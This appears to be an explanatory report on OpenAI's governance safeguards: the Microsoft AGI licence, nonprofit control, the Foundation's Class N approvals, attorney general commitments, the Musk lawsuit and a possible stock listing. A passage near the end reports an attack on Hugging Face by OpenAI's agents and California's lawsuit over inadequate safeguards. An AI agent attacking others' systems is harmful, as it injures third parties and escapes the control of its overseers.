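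Excluding AGI from Microsoft's license may not have kept Microsoft far behind OpenAI. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a forum post, complains that nobody outside the companies knew whether OpenAI had to share everything except AGI. Brockman described licensing as optional in 2019, but later contracts may have been stricter. If Microsoft had the last model before AGI and knew how OpenAI had trained it, Microsoft might have needed only months to build its own AGI.

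Even a few months could matter with a technology this powerful. The clause favoured the nonprofit in cases of doubt, and Microsoft needed permission to use AGI. Microsoft now has a licence, so anyone who wants to keep AGI from it needs a reason that the contract allows. The safety guardrails may provide one if the system is dangerous, depending on their unpublished wording. They are less likely to help if the system is safe to use but gives its owners too much economic power, which was Altman's worry in 2020.

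The April amendment improved one thing by making Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI could now also license AGI to a public laboratory or to Microsoft's competitors, which might stop one company from controlling it. But if the Foundation decided in 2027 that no company should have AGI and wanted to hand it to an international body, Microsoft would still hold its licence through 2032. The Foundation has no power to cancel a contract that OpenAI Group has signed.

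## How easily can each set of safeguards be changed, and who outside can object?

Under both structures, the nonprofit's board could agree to give up the safeguards. Since October 2025 it has had to warn California and Delaware before agreeing to the most serious changes, but neither state can veto them. An attorney general who objects has to persuade the board or go to court. Members of the public cannot sue OpenAI Group for neglecting its mission. Until the company lists its shares, only very large shareholders can.

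### Changing the 2019 terms

OpenAI altered the 2019 terms several times before it replaced them. By the end of 2023 it had moved the business into limited liability companies, agreed to let at least one profit cap rise by 20% a year, and reportedly agreed with Microsoft on a financial test for AGI. The public learned of the rising cap and the AGI test from news reports.

These terms were in contracts, and the parties to a contract can usually rewrite it if they all agree. The investors gained from a higher cap, so only the nonprofit had a reason to refuse, and its board agreed to the change. The public, which the safeguards were supposed to protect, was not a party to any of the contracts.

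The nonprofit's legal status was harder to change. Its certificate dedicated its property to charity, and OpenAI (2017) had registered it under California's law on the supervision of charities. Two attorneys general could therefore sue its directors for misusing that property. When the board tried to end nonprofit control, this power mattered more than anything in the contracts.

### What stopped the December 2024 plan?

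On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that a new public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff to run charitable programmes in areas such as health care and education. One reason OpenAI gave for the change was that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests" of the people who would finance the mission, a restriction OpenAI had presented as a protection in 2019.

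Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news of OpenAI's restructuring plan got out. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to block the restructuring and transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent charities. Not For Private Gain sent its open letter to both attorneys general on 17 April. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

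The 2019 documents could not have stopped the plan by themselves, because the nonprofit's board, which was responsible for upholding them, wanted the change. In its letter, Not For Private Gain argued that the certificate made any wish to build AGI secondary to the charitable purpose. That was a good reading, but someone with the power to sue had to act on it.

The attorneys general had that power, though they might not have won. In a letter to Bonta ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers denied that the nonprofit had ever diverted charitable assets. The petitioners had compared OpenAI to health charities that became businesses in the 1990s. The lawyers answered that those cases relied on a California statute about health facilities, which did not cover OpenAI. They declined, for the time being, to argue whether California or Delaware law applied. A court might have taken years to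 settle these questions.

OpenAI could not easily wait, because recent investors had made their funding conditional on a change of structure. The blogger jeanne-s (2026) writes that SoftBank had offered $30 billion but threatened to cut this to $20 billion unless OpenAI removed the profit caps. Even a lawsuit that OpenAI eventually won could therefore have cost it a lot of money.

When it announced the reversal, OpenAI credited conversations with "civic leaders" and discussions with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice put it more strongly, saying that the change followed "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI most likely reversed course because the attorneys general could use charity law to threaten a delay it could not accept, while the public campaign gave them arguments and political support. The petitioners had no comparable legal power.

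OpenAI also gave up less in the concession than it may have seemed, because investors wanted ordinary shares without caps, and OpenAI could provide those while leaving the nonprofit in control. The board would have had a much harder choice if investors had insisted on electing the directors.

The reversal settled little except who would appoint the company's directors. A week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) said that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had to give more detail. The attorneys general spent almost six more months negotiating the written commitments.

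### What the Foundation must approve

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of change as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock. The California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation to give the state at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to certain changes, and Delaware has a similar right to notice. The table compares the six approvals with California's right to notice.

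| Change at OpenAI Group | Must the Foundation approve? | Must California get 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the corporate governance guidelines | Yes | No |
| Amending Article III of the certificate, which contains the mission | Yes | Yes, if the mission changes |
| Selling or merging the company, or selling material assets | Yes | Yes, if control changes |
| Issuing more Class N stock | Yes | Only if it involves one of the changes that require notice |
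| Creating or issuing other shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B | Yes | Yes, if it requires a charter amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint |
| Amending the certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder | Yes | Yes, if a charter amendment materially reduces Class N rights |

The Foundation must also give 21 days' notice before consenting to move either organisation's headquarters out of California. Such a move would not directly affect the mission, but the state could lose jobs and tax revenue, which the memorandum discusses at some length.

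More changes require the Foundation's approval than require notice to California. Article III also contains the rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues. OpenAI Group would need the Foundation's approval to delete that rule, even if it kept its mission statement. The Foundation might not have to give California 21 days' notice, because the memorandum requires notice only of a change to "the PBC mission". But the memorandum also commits OpenAI to having the safety rule in the certificate, so Bonta could object that deleting it broke the agreement. Anyone could find the amendment once OpenAI Group filed it in Delaware.

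These approvals protect the Foundation well against an outside buyer. Even a buyer who bought every other shareholder's stake could not change OpenAI Group's mission without the Foundation's consent.

They do much less to restrain OpenAI's own directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's nine-member board. Six of them would be a majority on each board, so the same six people could propose a change at the company and approve it at the Foundation. They would have to apply different duties at the two meetings, but they would not have to convince anyone else.

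### What OpenAI can change more easily

Many of OpenAI's safety rules are in company policies. The attorney general agreements preserve the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a model, but they do not fix the risk thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous models.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The older policy commits OpenAI to working with outside testers, but under the newer one OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The older policy also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the newer one largely leaves them out. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the newer, weaker policy.

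OpenAI has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, and in August 2026 it promised to strengthen it. But it could weaken either policy without needing any of the Foundation's six approvals. The safety committee might be able to object, because OpenAI agreed to give it the right to approve the company's safety actions. Whether that right covers policy changes probably depends on the unpublished contract.

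The committee's powers come from a resolution of the nonprofit's board, which can presumably amend it. The Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period, so a day's warning might be enough.

### Could the Foundation give up its Class N stock?

The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N stock. The memorandum leaves the decision "in the control of the NFP Board", meaning the nonprofit's board.

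Suppose that in 2028 OpenAI Group needs $200 billion, and investors offer the money only if ordinary shareholders can elect the directors. The company offers the Foundation additional shares worth $30 billion in exchange for the Foundation's Class N stock.

1. **The Foundation votes.** If an ordinary majority is enough, six of the eleven directors can accept the offer. They must serve the mission, so they would have to argue that the money would do more for humanity than the power to choose the company's board. They could point to the medical research that $30 billion would pay for.

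2. **The Foundation notifies the attorneys general.** The memorandum's list of changes that require notice does not mention a surrender of the Class N stock. It does include a change of control and any charter amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, and this exchange would almost certainly involve at least one of them. The Foundation could argue that giving up its own stock is different from "consenting" to a change at the company, but few judges would find that convincing.

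3. **The attorneys general review the exchange.** In California, the 21 days do not begin until the Foundation has supplied all the material facts. Bonta or his successor could ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

4. **An attorney general objects.** The memorandum refers to the cost of "making the determination", which sounds as if the state will approve or reject the exchange. But nothing in it requires the Foundation to wait for approval once the notice period has passed. To stop the exchange, the attorney general would need the Foundation to back down or a court to issue an order.

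5. **A court considers the objection.** It would be hard to claim that the surrender itself broke the memorandum, which leaves the decision to the board. The attorney general would have a better chance of showing that the directors had breached their duty to the charity, perhaps by selling control too cheaply or by putting the company's investors first.

6. **The exchange takes effect.** If nobody stopped it, the Foundation would lose its power to appoint directors and all six approvals, since these last only as long as it holds the stock. It would keep its ordinary shares.

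The memorandum's other commitments, such as the safety committee's powers and the annual report, do not depend on the Class N stock, but they might become harder to enforce. OpenAI Group is not a party to the memorandum, which is only between California's attorney general and the nonprofit. At present, the Foundation could replace the company's directors if the company ignored a commitment. After the exchange, the Foundation would have to rely on its contracts with the company, and California might have to argue that the nonprofit's promises still bound a business the nonprofit no longer controlled.

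### Is notice as good as a veto?

Advance notice is weaker than a veto, but it can still change the outcome. The attorneys general had no formal veto over the December 2024 plan either, and OpenAI abandoned a central part of it. With three weeks' warning, an attorney general could ask a court to preserve the Class N stock until it hears the case. That would be much easier than restoring the Foundation's control after investors have paid $200 billion for shares.

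The period is short, however. Jennings's review of the restructuring lasted 384 days, about eighteen times as long. OpenAI gave California formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October 2025, and the memorandum is dated 27 October. California could finish that quickly because it had already been studying the plan for months, and it might be less prepared for a change it didn't expect.

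The notice is also useful only if the attorney general is willing to act on it. A future attorney general might have other priorities, or might not want to fight one of California's most valuable companies. If neither state objected within the 21 days, the Foundation could go ahead.

The Class N stock protects the directors as well as the mission, because without it ordinary shareholders might elect a different board. The directors therefore have a selfish reason to keep the stock, which makes them less likely to give it up while they disagree with investors. Their self-interest offers little protection if the two groups agree, because investors could promise to keep the directors in office.

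### From general supervision to written commitments

Before October 2025, the nonprofit managed the whole business, so its directors had to answer for every decision under charity law. The attorneys general still supervise the nonprofit, but it now does less. In exchange, OpenAI made 20 commitments, by Not For Private Gain's count.

| | Before the recapitalization | Since the recapitalization |
|---|---|---|
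| What the nonprofit's directors answer for | All the business's decisions, and the charity's property | Appointing and removing directors, the six approvals, safety oversight, and the charity's property |
| Meetings with California | No published requirement | OpenAI Group's leaders must be available every quarter, and a Foundation committee twice a year |
| Public reporting | The nonprofit's tax returns | Also an annual report on OpenAI Group's progress towards the mission |
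| Court for disputes | OpenAI had not conceded which state's law applied | The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum |

The attorneys general have lost some of their power to challenge decisions such as putting advertising in ChatGPT. Under the old structure, an attorney general who thought advertising harmed the mission could have challenged the nonprofit's directors for allowing it. OpenAI Group's board now makes that decision. Unless the advertising raised a safety issue, the attorney general would have to argue that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty by leaving that board in place, which would be much harder to prove.

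On safety, Not For Private Gain points out that the state attorneys general could intervene if the safety committee, for commercial reasons, failed to stop a dangerous release. The group thinks the attorneys general may do more in practice than they did before, even though their authority is narrower, because the new commitments give them specific promises to check and regular occasions to ask about them.

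The 2019 restructuring supports this view. OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that OpenAI had reported the creation of the capped-profit company to his office, and cited a charity registration renewal from November 2020, 20 months after OpenAI announced the company. The attorneys general may have asked questions privately, but nothing public from that time resembles the detailed commitments they obtained in 2025.

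The memorandum does not set fines. If OpenAI broke a commitment, California would probably ask the San Francisco court to order it to comply. Ending the memorandum requires the written consent of both OpenAI and the attorney general, and nothing in it gives the public a say in that decision.

### Why the public cannot sue over the mission

In 2017 Altman said, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." Humanity has no standing to sue as a group, so Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are everyone. If she decides not to sue, members of the public generally cannot sue in her place.

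Members of the public also have no right to sue OpenAI Group merely because they think it has put profit ahead of humanity. Under Delaware law, a public benefit corporation's directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's stated benefit or its conduct affects them. People can still sue OpenAI for injuring them or infringing their copyright.

Shareholders can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI Group's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 2% stake would be worth about $17 billion.

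Very few people or organizations could meet this requirement for suing. Microsoft and SoftBank could; jeanne-s puts SoftBank's stake at 11%. Greg Brockman's $30 billion stake might be enough for him to sue alone, and employees with smaller holdings could combine them. The Foundation also qualifies, but it can replace the directors, which would be quicker than suing them.

As jeanne-s points out, people with this much money in the company usually have a strong reason not to sue it for earning too much. Even a willing shareholder would struggle to win, because Delaware's balancing rule gives directors so much freedom. An article jeanne-s quotes found no reported case of a shareholder successfully suing to protect a company's public benefit.

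### What did Musk v. Altman decide?

Musk sued as a donor to enforce OpenAI's early promises. He asked the court to remove Altman from leadership and undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business. Former employees filed a brief supporting him that called the nonprofit's control a "fundamental safeguard" against OpenAI straying from its mission. OpenAI's lawyers later quoted the same brief to Bonta as praise for the structure.

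Musk had also asked California's attorney general for relator status, which would have let him sue in the state's name. The attorney general refused in April 2025. Musk therefore had to rely on his own claims, including that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for the purpose he intended.

In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, which ended the case without a ruling on whether a donor can enforce such promises. The lawsuit will leave that question open unless a higher court overturns the finding. A donor who sued promptly over a future change could avoid Musk's timing problem, but would still have to prove that the donation created enforceable duties.

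The lawsuit failed, but it gave outsiders information that the attorney general agreements had not. OpenAI's leaders had to testify under oath at the trial, and the court made contracts and internal documents public. Much of what people now know about the profit caps, Altman's investments and the safety committee comes from the case.

### The first year of oversight

OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates "its progress toward its mission". This goes further than Delaware law, which requires a public benefit corporation to report at least every two years, and only to its shareholders. By early September 2026 OpenAI had not published its first report, but the first year was not due to end until late October.

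The memorandum does not require an outside auditor or list the subjects that the report must cover. OpenAI could fill the report with examples of ChatGPT helping doctors and students, and say little about decisions in which profit and safety conflicted. Not For Private Gain asked for information on eight subjects, including the safety committee's work and specific figures for its budget and staff, so that readers could see whether they grew from year to year.

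Not For Private Gain presumes that the meetings with California have taken place, but nothing about their frequency or content is public. Keeping the meetings private may encourage OpenAI to be candid with the state. It also prevents outsiders from judging whether the state is asking difficult questions.

By early September, the California attorney general's office was investigating an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

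The lawsuit shows that the state is willing to take OpenAI to court. It is weaker evidence that the 2025 structure works, because a state can also sue an ordinary company for endangering the public. The investigation became public only after the attack, so it provides little evidence about whether the quarterly meetings can help the state discover a danger in time.

On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for stronger rules under SB 53, including independent audits and shutdown controls. OpenAI's directors can vote to remove a company policy, but they could not remove such rules if the legislature adopted them.

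### What would a stock market listing change?

On the day the recapitalization closed, Altman called a public share offering "the most likely path" for the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). When OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an IPO in June 2026, it said some of its plans would probably be easier as a private company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted in the article, said OpenAI had few other places to find the enormous amount of capital it needed.

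That need could give investors leverage over the Class N stock. OpenAI's announcement did not explain what would happen to that stock, and the filing is confidential. Companies often rearrange their classes of shares before they list, so the group Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive the listing.

OpenAI Group could list on a stock exchange without the Foundation giving up control. It could sell ordinary shares to the public and leave the Class N stock with the Foundation, and buyers would know before they invested that they could not elect the board. Not For Private Gain calls for the Foundation to publish its approval if the offering involves any of the six changes that need it, but the memorandum does not require publication.

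A listing would also let many more people sue over the mission. Section 367 lowers the ownership requirement for companies on a national stock exchange to $2 million worth of shares, if that is less than 2% of the company. At a valuation of $852 billion, the minimum would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. A small charitable foundation could buy enough shares to sue, or several people could combine their holdings.

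Winning a lawsuit would be no easier than before, and investors who wanted more profit could use the same rule to argue that OpenAI Group's directors had neglected shareholders by, say, giving schools too much free computing power. The certificate protects directors who put the mission first on safety and security, but they could face lawsuits from both sides over other decisions.
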